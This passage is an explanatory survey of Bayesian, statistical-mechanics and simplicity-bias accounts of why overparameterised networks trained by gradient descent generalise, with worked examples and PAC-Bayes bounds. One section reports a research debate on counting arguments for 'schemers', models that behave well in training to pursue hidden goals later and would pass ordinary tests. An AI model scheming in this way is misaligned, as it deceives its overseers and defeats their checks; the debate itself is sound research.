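# Free-energy and Bayesian accounts of which models gradient training selects, and simplicity bias

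## Many networks fit the data: probability, entropy and free energy

A neural network is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training is the search for weights that reproduce a set of examples. In many modern networks the weights outnumber the examples, so many settings of the weights reproduce the examples perfectly but give different outputs for other inputs. Training finds one of these settings, which often does well on new inputs.

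One family of theories treats this outcome as a matter of probability. Some functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others, so a search that ends at a typical point will tend to end on one of them. The mathematics comes from Bayesian statistics and statistical mechanics (the physics of systems with very many parts), which share their central equations. The problem is still open. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, covers the question of which fitting algorithm training selects.

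### The random-label experiment

A loss function measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct labels. Training loss is its value on the examples that the training procedure works with, and test loss is its value on examples kept apart. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a small random batch $B$ of examples and moves the weights $w$ a short step downhill on that batch's average loss:

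$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The rule refers only to training loss.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a low training loss does not guarantee good performance on new data. They replaced all the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks on them. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. The SGD settings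 were the same in both cases, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.20% without any retuning.

Explicit regularisers, techniques that reduce how much a network fits noise, explain only a small part of the difference. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%.

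A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can output any chosen numbers on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that they fall in some order, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each input. Each unit outputs zero below its threshold, so the first input activates only the first unit and determines its output weight. The second input then determines the second output weight, and so on. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights. The Inception network had sixteen times as many.

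In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the experiment undercuts the suggestion that SGD can reach only a small, simple part of what the network can express. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, classical learning theory implies that training error would be close to the error rate on fresh data. With unpredictable labels, the network would then have made errors on the training set, but it made almost none. SGD can therefore reach functions that merely memorise. Such functions also exist for the true labels. If we add extra images with deliberately wrong labels to the true training set and fit everything, the resulting weights are perfect on the original examples and wrong on the extra ones. Ordinary training does not find such weights, and fit alone cannot explain why.

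### Weights, functions and volume

SGD adjusts a network's weights, but generalisation is a property of the function the network computes, so the theories must relate weights to functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The map is many-to-one. For instance, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but leaves the function the same.

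If the weights are drawn at random from a stated distribution, called the prior, then the probability that the network computes a function $f$ is the prior over functions, $P(f)$. This probability is also the volume of $f$, which is the share of weight space, as measured by the prior, in which the network computes $f$.

Volume depends on the prior. Suppose a single weight $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so that the region $w<0.1$ has volume 0.1. If we instead describe the same network by $u=w^2$ and make $u$ uniform, the same region has volume 0.01. Balasubramanian (1996), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions*, raises this objection to uniform priors and recommends Jeffreys' prior, which gives equal weight to distributions that data can tell apart, whatever the coordinates. Studies of neural networks mostly use a cruder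 prior, such as a Gaussian similar to the one used to initialize training. That choice is defensible, but every statement they make about volume depends on it.

### The Boltzmann distribution and free energy

Statistical mechanics has a standard way of weighing how good a state is against how many states are like it. Let a system have states numbered $i$, each with an energy $E_i$. For a network, a state is a setting of the weights and its energy is its loss. The Boltzmann distribution, or Gibbs distribution, at temperature $T$ gives state $i$ the probability

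$$p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{-E_j/T}.$$

The normalising sum $Z$ is called the partition function. Near zero temperature, the states of lowest energy have almost all the probability. At high temperature, all states are about equally probable.

Write $U=\sum_i p_iE_i$ for the average energy and $S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ for the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution spreads and equals $\ln k$ when $k$ states share the probability equally. The free energy is $F=-T\ln Z$. To connect the three, take the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula:

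$$\ln p_i=-\frac{E_i}{T}-\ln Z.$$

Multiplying by $-p_i$ and summing over all states gives $S=U/T+\ln Z$. Multiplying by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$F=U-TS.$$

Temperature thus sets how much additional energy a unit increase in entropy offsets. The Boltzmann distribution minimizes $U-TS$, and any other distribution $q$ over the same states exceeds that minimum by $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the Boltzmann distribution. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

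The sum can also run over only part of the states. A region $A$ has its own partial sum $Z_A$ and its own free energy $F_A=-T\ln Z_A$, and its probability is

$$P(A)=\frac{Z_A}{Z}=e^{-(F_A-F)/T}.$$

Low free energy means high probability, and a region can have low free energy because its states have low energy or because there are many of them.

For example, suppose one state has energy 0 and a thousand states each have energy 1. The single state has Boltzmann weight 1, and the thousand together have weight $1000\,e^{-1/T}$. These weights are equal at $T=1/\ln 1000\approx0.145$. Above that temperature the thousand are more probable as a group, and below it the single state is. The thousand hold about 4% of the probability at $T=0.1$ and about 87% at $T=0.2$. Yet at every temperature the single state is more probable than any one of the thousand. It is easy to misapply these theories by confusing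 the most probable point with the most probable region.

### The same formula in Bayesian statistics

A Bayesian begins with a prior density $\pi(w)$ over the weights and a likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update on the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,\pi(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,\pi(w)\,dw.$$

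The denominator $p(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence: the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Let the energy be the negative log-likelihood, $E(w)=-\ln p(D\mid w)$, and set $T=1$. Then $e^{-E(w)}$ is the likelihood, and Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{\pi(w)\,e^{-E(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int\pi(w)\,e^{-E(w)}\,dw=p(D).$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, with states weighted by the prior. Its free energy is $F=-\ln Z=-\ln p(D)$, the negative log marginal likelihood. The correspondence is exact. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is a negative log-likelihood, so the energy is the training loss summed over the examples.

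The decomposition $F=U-TS$ survives if entropy is taken relative to the prior, $S=-\int p(w\mid D)\ln\frac{p(w\mid D)}{\pi(w)}\,dw$. This quantity is zero when the data change nothing and negative otherwise. With $T=1$,

$$-\ln p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\left[-\ln p(D\mid w)\right]}_{U}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(p(w\mid D)\,\|\,\pi(w)\right)}_{-S}.$$

The average misfit and the narrowing of the prior add up to the free energy.

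If the energy is the average loss per example instead of the sum, the same posterior has temperature $1/n$ for $n$ examples. Balasubramanian uses this convention, in which more data means a lower temperature. In the thousand-state case, with an energy gap of 1 per example, the thousand states together are more probable than the single lower-energy state after six examples and less probable after seven, because $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. This temperature is a notational device in Bayesian inference. The noise of SGD suggests another temperature, which depends on learning rate and batch size and need not equal $1/n$.

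Matters simplify when the likelihood is 1 for weights that give every training label correctly and 0 for all others, the case that Valle Pérez and colleagues adopt. Energy is then zero or infinite, the posterior is the prior cut down to the fitting weights, and $Z$ is the total volume of those weights. Each fitting function has posterior probability

$$P(f\mid D)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }D}P(g)}.$$

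Suppose exactly two functions fit the data, with volumes $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. The posterior odds are 1000 to 1 in favor of the first. Their free energies are 13.8 and 20.7, and the difference of 6.9 is the log of those odds, $\ln 1000$. Drawing random weights until a draw fits the data would take about a million attempts on average, and would produce the first function about 999 times in 1000.

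These odds compare only the two functions. If ten thousand more functions of volume $10^{-9}$ each also fit the data, their joint volume is about $10^{-5}$, ten times that of the large function. An argument that training favours good functions because they are large must therefore compare the total volume of good functions with that of bad ones, since the bad functions may be individually small but very numerous.

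### The Occam factor

The link between volume and simplicity is older than deep learning. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, asked how to choose between whole models, for example between a cubic and a polynomial of higher degree, when the more flexible one always fits at least as well. His answer was to compare their marginal likelihoods. When the posterior has a single sharp peak, that integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

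$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid \hat w)\times\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the most probable setting, $\Delta w$ is the width of the posterior and $\Delta_0w$ is the width of a uniform prior. The ratio $\Delta w/\Delta_0w$ is the Occam factor, an idea that MacKay credits to Gull and Jeffreys. If the prior for a parameter has width 10 and the posterior has width 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.01 and the parameter adds 4.6 to the free energy. Two such parameters add 9.2. Parameters that need no fine tuning add almost nothing.

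For $k$ parameters and a Gaussian peak, the factor is $\pi(\hat w)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2}$, where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at the peak. A flat peak has a small determinant and so a large factor. Balasubramanian carries the expansion further and finds that in regular models each parameter adds $\frac12\ln n$ to the free energy. Neural networks break the assumption behind this result because continuous families of weights can give the same function, so the determinant can vanish. Singular learning theory therefore replaces half the parameter count with the learning coefficient.

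MacKay's razor compares models, while the question about training compares regions inside one network. The algebra carries over because a region with its share of the prior behaves like a small model of its own. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, apply it to separate minima of the loss. With $P$ examples, $N$ weights and $\alpha=P/N$, they give each minimum an effective free energy

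$$F=u+\frac{1}{\alpha}(h-s).$$

The term $u$ is the mean training error, $h$ penalises large weights, and $s$ is an entropy that grows as the minimum gets wider. The ratio $1/\alpha$ of weights to examples acts as the temperature, so with little data a wide, shallow minimum can outweigh a narrow, deep one. The derivation needs non-zero curvature in every direction, which the paper says may fail in large networks. The paper's claim that its entropy does not depend on how one parametrises the network is too strong, because the determinant changes with the coordinates and only its combination with the prior density stays fixed.

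### Learning as statistical mechanics

Physicists had reached similar ideas a few years before MacKay's paper. The 1987 paper *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* describes training data as narrowing an ensemble of networks to those that fit. If the possible weights produce $2^{S_0}$ different functions, then about $S_0$ yes-or-no examples are enough to narrow them to one. A network that could compute every function would have to be trained on every input, and could not generalise at all.

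Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, showed that in such an ensemble the learning curve depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed before any learning. This is because a network with accuracy $g$ on fresh examples has probability $g^m$ of getting all $m$ of them right and so remaining in the ensemble. If a millionth of the volume belongs to networks with 99% accuracy and the rest to networks that guess between two labels, the odds against the good networks start at a million to one. Each example multiplies the odds in their favour by 1.98, so after 21 examples they hold most of the remaining volume. A rare good function can therefore come to dominate after few examples, provided that its starting volume is not extremely small and that learning really consists of this kind of elimination.

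Levin, Tishby and Solla, in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), required that minimising error be equivalent to maximising likelihood, and from this obtained a Gibbs distribution over networks with a fixed architecture. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), instead assumed that training is a random process that settles into a Gibbs distribution at some temperature. Much of the later dispute is about whether SGD behaves that way. In a comment in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay recommended energy and entropy, bits and description lengths, and likelihoods with Occam factors as complementary languages.

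### Volume, training and generalisation

The equations above hold for any network, prior and data set, so by themselves they predict very little about deep learning. Predictions also require other facts, starting with which functions have large volume. This depends on the architecture and the prior, and one can study it without training anything. The functions with large volume might be simple in some measurable sense, or they might merely be constant, or no function might have much more volume than the others.

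Valle Pérez and colleagues state as an informal assumption that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", which would make training favour functions that occupy more volume in parameter space. This does not hold exactly in linear regression with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD started from zero can move only along combinations of the training inputs, so when it fits the data it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest norm. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, that solution is the mean of the posterior over exact fits. A random draw from the posterior would vary around the mean in every direction that the data leave undetermined, whereas SGD returns the mean every time. The mean can predict better than a typical draw.

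Even if training did sample functions by volume, that would not show that the functions with large volume are the ones that predict well. Posterior odds of 1000 to 1 favour the larger function whether it is right or wrong about new images. In practice, MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) reports a good correlation between evidence and generalisation only for models well matched to the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to simplicity in general. Classical theory proves that a simple class of functions keeps training error close to true error, but they know of no comparable theorem that makes an individually simple function a good predictor. If large volume does lead to good predictions, some fact about real data must explain why.

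## Sampling functions uniformly and sampling weights uniformly

A learner that picks at random from everything that fits the data can give equal probability to every function that fits, or to every setting of the weights that fits. A learner that samples functions uniformly cannot generalise at all, but one that samples weights uniformly can, provided that the parameter-function map assigns enough volume in weight space to functions like the true one.

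### A uniform draw over functions

A Boolean function of 7 bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ such functions. Suppose a learner is given the correct outputs for 64 inputs and then draws a function uniformly from those that agree with all 64. There are $2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$ functions to draw from, one for each way of filling in the other 64 outputs.

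For any unseen input, the remaining functions form pairs that differ only at that input, so exactly half of them output 0 there and half output 1. The drawn function is therefore wrong at that input with probability one half, whatever the true function is. Over the 64 unseen inputs, the number of errors is distributed like the number of heads in 64 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4. The chance of 16 errors or fewer is about one in 26,000.

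More labels do not help the learner predict the inputs it hasn't seen. After 127 labels, two functions remain, and they differ only on the last input. Even if the true function is as simple as "output the first bit", the learner can only guess its value there, because a uniform prior over functions is equivalent to an independent coin toss for every input, and the results of some tosses carry no information about the others.

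### A uniform draw over weights

A toy network has eleven weights, each either 0 or 1. One weight switches a block on or off, and the other ten determine what the block does. With the block off, all $2^{10}=1024$ settings of the other ten weights give the same function. With the block on, each setting gives a different function, so the network can compute 1,025 functions in total. A uniform draw over functions picks the "off" function about 0.1% of the time. A uniform draw over weights picks it half of the time, because half of the 2,048 weight settings compute it, and picks each of the other functions with probability $1/2048$.

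The exhaustive learning model of Schwartz and colleagues is an early study of learning by such draws. They took networks with binary weights, so that the ensemble was finite, and solved a simple Boolean learning problem numerically. They tracked the ensemble's entropy, a measure of how varied the surviving networks still are, and its average generalisation ability as the number $m$ of training examples grew. Let $\rho_0(g)$ be the share of the ensemble that has accuracy $g$ before any training. Weighting each accuracy by its survival probability $g^m$ gives the distribution among survivors and their average accuracy:

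$$\rho_m(g)=\frac{g^m\rho_0(g)}{\int_0^1 h^m\rho_0(h)\,dh},\qquad G_m=\int_0^1 g\,\rho_m(g)\,dg.$$

The formula averages over possible training sets, so it describes a particular one well only if the surviving volume varies little between them.

The starting distribution $\rho_0$ depends on whether one samples functions or weights uniformly. A function of 30 bits has about a billion possible inputs. If all such functions are equally likely, their accuracies have a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 0.000015. Multiplying such a narrow peak by $g^m$ barely moves it. With $N$ inputs, the average accuracy rises from $\frac12$ to about $\frac12+\frac{m}{2N}$, and this increase is exactly what the learner gains by memorising the $m$ examples. Functions with 99% accuracy exist, but their share is roughly one in $10^{300{,}000{,}000}$, compared with one in a million in the earlier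 example of a network ensemble.

### From prior mass to a bound on error

A large share of the prior also gives a guarantee about error. The simplest derivation uses guess and check, which draws weights at random until they fit all the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the argument to Berchenko (2024), who studied an equivalent "naive algorithm", and to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024).

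Let $p$ be the prior probability that one guess computes the target function, meaning the function that produced the labels. Any such guess fits the data, so the search takes at most $1/p$ guesses on average. Now consider a guess whose true error rate is above $\epsilon$. The guess did not depend on the data, so its chance of getting all $n$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. Among $K$ guesses, the chance that any one of them has such a high error and fits anyway is at most $Ke^{-\epsilon n}$. If we want this chance to be no more than $\delta$, we can take

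$$\epsilon=\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $K$ around $1/p$, the error is at most roughly $\ln(1/p)/n$. Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure as in effect choosing from a class of about $1/p$ hypotheses. Classical learning theory already bounds the error of choosing from a finite class, but here the prior determines the size of the class, rather than the number of weights.

PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomised learner by how far its posterior lies from its prior, gives a stronger version. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let $P$ be the prior mass of all the weights that fit, whether or not they compute the target, so that $P\ge p$. The posterior is the prior restricted to those weights, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior is exactly $\ln(1/P)$. This is also the free energy of the fitting weights. With probability at least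 $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the average error of a draw from the posterior satisfies

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $P=10^{-100}$ and $n=10{,}000$, then $\ln(1/P)\approx230$ and the main term is 2.3%. Requiring 99% confidence adds about 0.1 percentage points. The bound can still be good when $P$ is this small because it depends on $P$ only through its logarithm.

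This is easier to see if we add the labels one at a time. Each label removes the remaining weights that get it wrong, and the fraction of volume that survives is the probability that weights drawn at random just before that step would predict the label correctly. $P$ is the product of these 10,000 fractions. If $P$ is $10^{-100}$, their geometric mean is about 0.977, so a typical label removes only about 2.3% of the remaining volume. Weights drawn at random from those that fit the earlier labels would therefore predict most new labels correctly.

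Under a uniform prior over Boolean functions, by contrast, each label removes exactly half of the remaining functions, so $P=2^{-n}$. The main term is then $\ln2\approx0.69$ for every $n$, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing, 0.5.

The bound also avoids the problem that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues raised with random labels. A bound based on capacity alone is not useful for a network that can fit any labelling, but the volume of weights that fit a labelling cannot be large for every labelling. With two classes, 10,000 images have about $10^{3010}$ possible labellings, and their volumes add up to 1. At most $10^{100}$ labellings can therefore have a volume of $10^{-100}$ or more, and a random labelling will almost certainly not be among them, even if the network can fit it perfectly.

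The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The prior must not depend on the training data. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs, so the bound does not cover a network that is given a different kind of input after training. The weights must fit every training label, although other versions of PAC-Bayes allow some training error. Most importantly for deep learning, the learner must sample from the restricted prior. The bound limits the average error over all fitting weights, and a search procedure that favors unusual ones could do much better or worse. Guess-and-check experiments compare networks sampled from the restricted prior with networks produced by gradient training.

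The bound also doesn't explain why $P$ should be large for real tasks. Measuring $P=10^{-100}$ by guessing would take about $10^{100}$ attempts, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly. Pakman and colleagues hold that the large volume of good solutions is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. If random weights favour simple functions, and the target is simple, then $P$ is not too small. Both premises need separate evidence. The bound would also hold for a prior that favoured an arbitrary set of complicated functions, but it would then be useful only for targets in that set.

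### What "uniform over weights" leaves open

No probability distribution is uniform over the whole real line, so sampling real-valued weights requires either a finite range or a non-uniform distribution such as a Gaussian. The choice of scale affects which functions are likely. A unit that computes $\tanh(wx)$ is nearly linear in $x$ when $w$ is small and nearly a step when $w$ is large, so widening the range makes abrupt functions more likely relative to smooth ones. Parameterisation also matters, as in the earlier case of $w$ and $w^2$. Binary weights require no choice of range or scale, but the distribution over functions still depends on the architecture.

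In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) draw each weight independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. They divide each layer's weights by the square root of its number of inputs, so that outputs keep a similar size as the network gets wider. For results about depth, they also rescale the weights so that the product of all the layers has norm 1.

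Their test problem is to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are combinations of just a few patterns, from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. For the activation functions they consider, including the linear one, they prove that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent, in contrast, is known to generalise well on this type of problem. But with linear activation and the rescaled Gaussian prior, guess and check improves as the network gets deeper, until it recovers the matrix perfectly.

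In the linear case, this happens because each entry of a product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms. In the limit of infinite width, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so measuring some directions gives no information about the others. A uniform prior over Boolean functions fails for the same reason, and here an ordinary prior over weights reproduces that failure. By contrast, a product of many random matrices of fixed width is dominated by a single pattern and so has nearly rank one, which suits a low-rank target. Drawing weights at random therefore does not guarantee a useful prior over functions.

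### Counting arguments about scheming

The choice of what to count also matters in a dispute about the goals that future AI systems might acquire. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the space will probably give an X. A draw requires a probability distribution, which the pattern does not specify.

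Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument about schemers. A schemer is a system that behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a goal extending beyond the episode on which it is rewarded. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, because the goal itself has to favour the rewarded behaviour. By contrast, a schemer could have almost any long-range goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well during training. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore earn high reward, and the argument concludes that, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

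Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so unless we have reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits this is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise, because generalising requires fairly specific outputs on new inputs, while overfitting allows almost any. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are $10^8$ pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. A training set of 992 sums shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits. A function sampled uniformly from those that remain would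 get a new sum right once in 19,999 tries, whereas real networks learn to add.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where chance was 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, and passed close to many of these bad solutions on the way.

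This is a sound objection to counting functions, but Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. The principle assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we know of no reason to favour any, so its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we applied it to the angles at which a die can come to rest, rather than to its six faces, we would expect the die to end up balanced on a corner quite often. They consider but do not accept a restricted version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies indifference only to the more fundamental variable when one variable explains another. Under Huemer's rule, counting over weights would be better justified than counting over functions, because the weights determine the function. The rule would still not settle which scale or parameterisation to use.

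Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier arguments about deceptive systems the essay criticised, replied in its discussion that Belrose and Pope should count parameters or programs instead. Suppose the data lie on a straight line, and consider all programs of 1,000 bits in a language that ignores unused bits. If the rule for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs compute the line. If a table of the training data takes 500 bits, only 500 are left, so at most $2^{500}$ programs use the table, however varied their behaviour on new inputs. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber those that use the table by a factor of at least $2^{400}$. Counting programs predicts generalisation here, so the failure of networks to overfit does not refute it.

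Counting in this way is the same as weighting functions by simplicity, where simpler functions are those whose programs must fix fewer bits. One commenter on the essay argues that a prior favouring short programs might well favour a system with an arbitrary goal, because "the goal is" followed by random bits is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Another commenter asks what counting adds once a simplicity prior supplies the probabilities. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

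Both sides of the dispute can use the same arithmetic, in which the odds depend on both the number of suitable goals and the prior mass of each resulting system. Suppose there are a million possible goals for a schemer and only one suitable goal for a non-schemer. If all the resulting systems have equal prior mass, schemers are a million times more likely. If each schemer needs 20 more bits than the non-schemer, its mass is smaller by a factor of $2^{20}$, which is slightly more than a million, so the odds are about even. At 30 more bits, the non-schemer is favoured by about a thousand to one.

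The strict counting argument therefore has to assume that schemers' masses are not much smaller than those of non-schemers. The hazy version assumes only that schemers' total mass is not negligible. Hubinger has to assume that the number of bits in a program is a fair guide to volume in a real network. Belrose disputes this, because training searches over the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure and size, not over programs of varying length. Hubinger answers that one can restrict the count to algorithms of fixed size, but concedes that nobody understands the parameter space of networks well enough to count over it effectively. Belrose and Pope estimate that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of uniform counting is not enough to justify this estimate, because the real measure must also strongly disfavour schemers. They briefly suggest some reasons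 why it would, for example that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. No one has turned these suggestions into an estimate of volume.

Overfitting also differs from scheming in that an ordinary test set can detect it. A network that overfits and one that generalises both fit the training data perfectly, but only the second does well on a test set, so decades of test results are evidence about which functions real training favours. A capable schemer, however, would also give the right answers on an ordinary test set, because doing so serves its goal. Good test accuracy shows that training does not sample functions uniformly, but it barely changes the prior odds between a schemer and a non-schemer.

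## Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Guess and check has a good error bound if random weights tend to give simple functions and the true labels follow a simple rule. Experiments on untrained networks support the claim about random weights, but how far it holds depends on the architecture and the measure of simplicity.

A parameter-function map has a simplicity bias if weights drawn from the prior give each simple function much more often than each complex one. Researchers also use "simplicity bias" for the tendency of networks to learn simple features of the data before complicated ones during training. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, distinguish the bias of the map from spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. The bias of the map is present before training, so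 it does not depend on the order in which a network learns.

### Measures of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a universal computer, one that can run any program. We can write a Boolean function of 7 bits as a string of 128 bits by listing its outputs for all inputs in numerical order. The function that outputs its first input bit becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a short program can print. Most strings have no such program, because there are $2^{128}$ strings of this length but fewer than $2^{100}$ programs shorter than 100 bits. At most one in $2^{28}$ of these functions, or about one in 270 million, therefore has a complexity below 100.

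Changing the universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, though for short strings this constant can matter. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can compute $K$ for every string. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore estimate it with Lempel–Ziv compression, which cuts a string into words, each being the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. If $N_w(x)$ is the number of words and $x^R$ is the reversed string, the complexity of a string of length $n$ is

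$$C_{LZ}(x)=\log_2 n\cdot\frac{N_w(x)+N_w(x^R)}{2},$$

except that strings of all zeros or all ones get $\log_2 n$. For 128-bit strings, a constant function has complexity 7. "Output the first bit" has three words in either direction, so its complexity is 21. A complexity of 84 means twelve words on average.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compare Lempel–Ziv complexity with several other measures. Entropy depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones. Boolean complexity counts the operations in a short logical expression for the function, and sensitivity measures count how often the output changes when one or two input bits change. These measures correlate but sometimes rank functions differently. "Output the first bit" has low Lempel–Ziv complexity but the highest possible entropy, because half of its outputs are 1. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are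 1, takes one line of code, but its output changes whenever any single input bit changes, and writing it as an "or" of "and" terms takes 64 terms for seven inputs.

### The coding-theorem bound

Suppose we feed random bits to a universal computer whose programs mark their own end. A particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. The shortest program that prints $x$ has $K(x)$ bits, so the computer prints $x$ with probability at least $2^{-K(x)}$. By Leonid Levin's 1974 coding theorem, the probability is also at most a constant times $2^{-K(x)}$, so the likely strings are the simple ones.

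A neural network is not a universal computer, but Dingle and colleagues derive a weaker result that holds for any computable map $g$ from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights, rounded to finite precision, and the output is the function the network computes. Given $g$ and the size $n$ of its inputs, a short program can evaluate $g$ on every input and tabulate the probability $P(x)$ of each output $x$. A standard code then gives $x$ a codeword of about $1-\log_2P(x)$ bits, so frequent outputs get shorter codewords than rare ones. For example, an output that occurs once in a thousand draws gets a codeword of about 11 bits.

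The codeword and the program together describe $x$, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If $K(x\mid g,n)$ is the length of that description for someone who already has $g$ and $n$, then

$$K(x\mid g,n)\le-\log_2P(x)+O(1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(x)\le2^{-K(x\mid g,n)+O(1)}.$$

When the map itself takes few bits to describe compared with a typical output, $K(x\mid g,n)$ is close to $K(x)$. Dingle and colleagues then replace $K$ with a computable estimate $\tilde K$ and put the unknown constants into two numbers, $a$ and $b$. For a network that computes function $f$, this gives

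$$P(f)\lesssim2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

They assume this last step rather than prove it, and then test it. They estimate $a$ as $\log_2N_O$ divided by the largest value of $\tilde K$, where $N_O$ is the number of possible outputs, and set $b=0$ by default. The bound fitted well for RNA folding and for models of the daily biological clock and financial trading.

The argument also requires a nonlinear map with many outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The outputs should not be mostly pseudorandom strings like the digits of π, which a short program can print but an ordinary compressor cannot shorten. The map must be simple, as a counterexample from Dingle and colleagues shows. They filled a 32-by-32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by vectors of 32 bits and recorded the sign of each component of the product. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the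 outputs, but the likely outputs were no simpler than the others. The matrix takes about a thousand bits to describe and each output only 32, so the details of the matrix determined which outputs were common. When they instead filled the matrix by shifting a single, very regular row, simplicity bias appeared.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks satisfy these conditions. A description of the map needs only the architecture and the procedure for evaluating it on every input, which takes far fewer bits than describing a typical Boolean function of many inputs. However, the bound does not show that a network has any bias, so the strength of the bias has to be measured. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bound also holds when the probabilities are close to uniform, and is then very loose for simple functions.

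### Random Boolean networks

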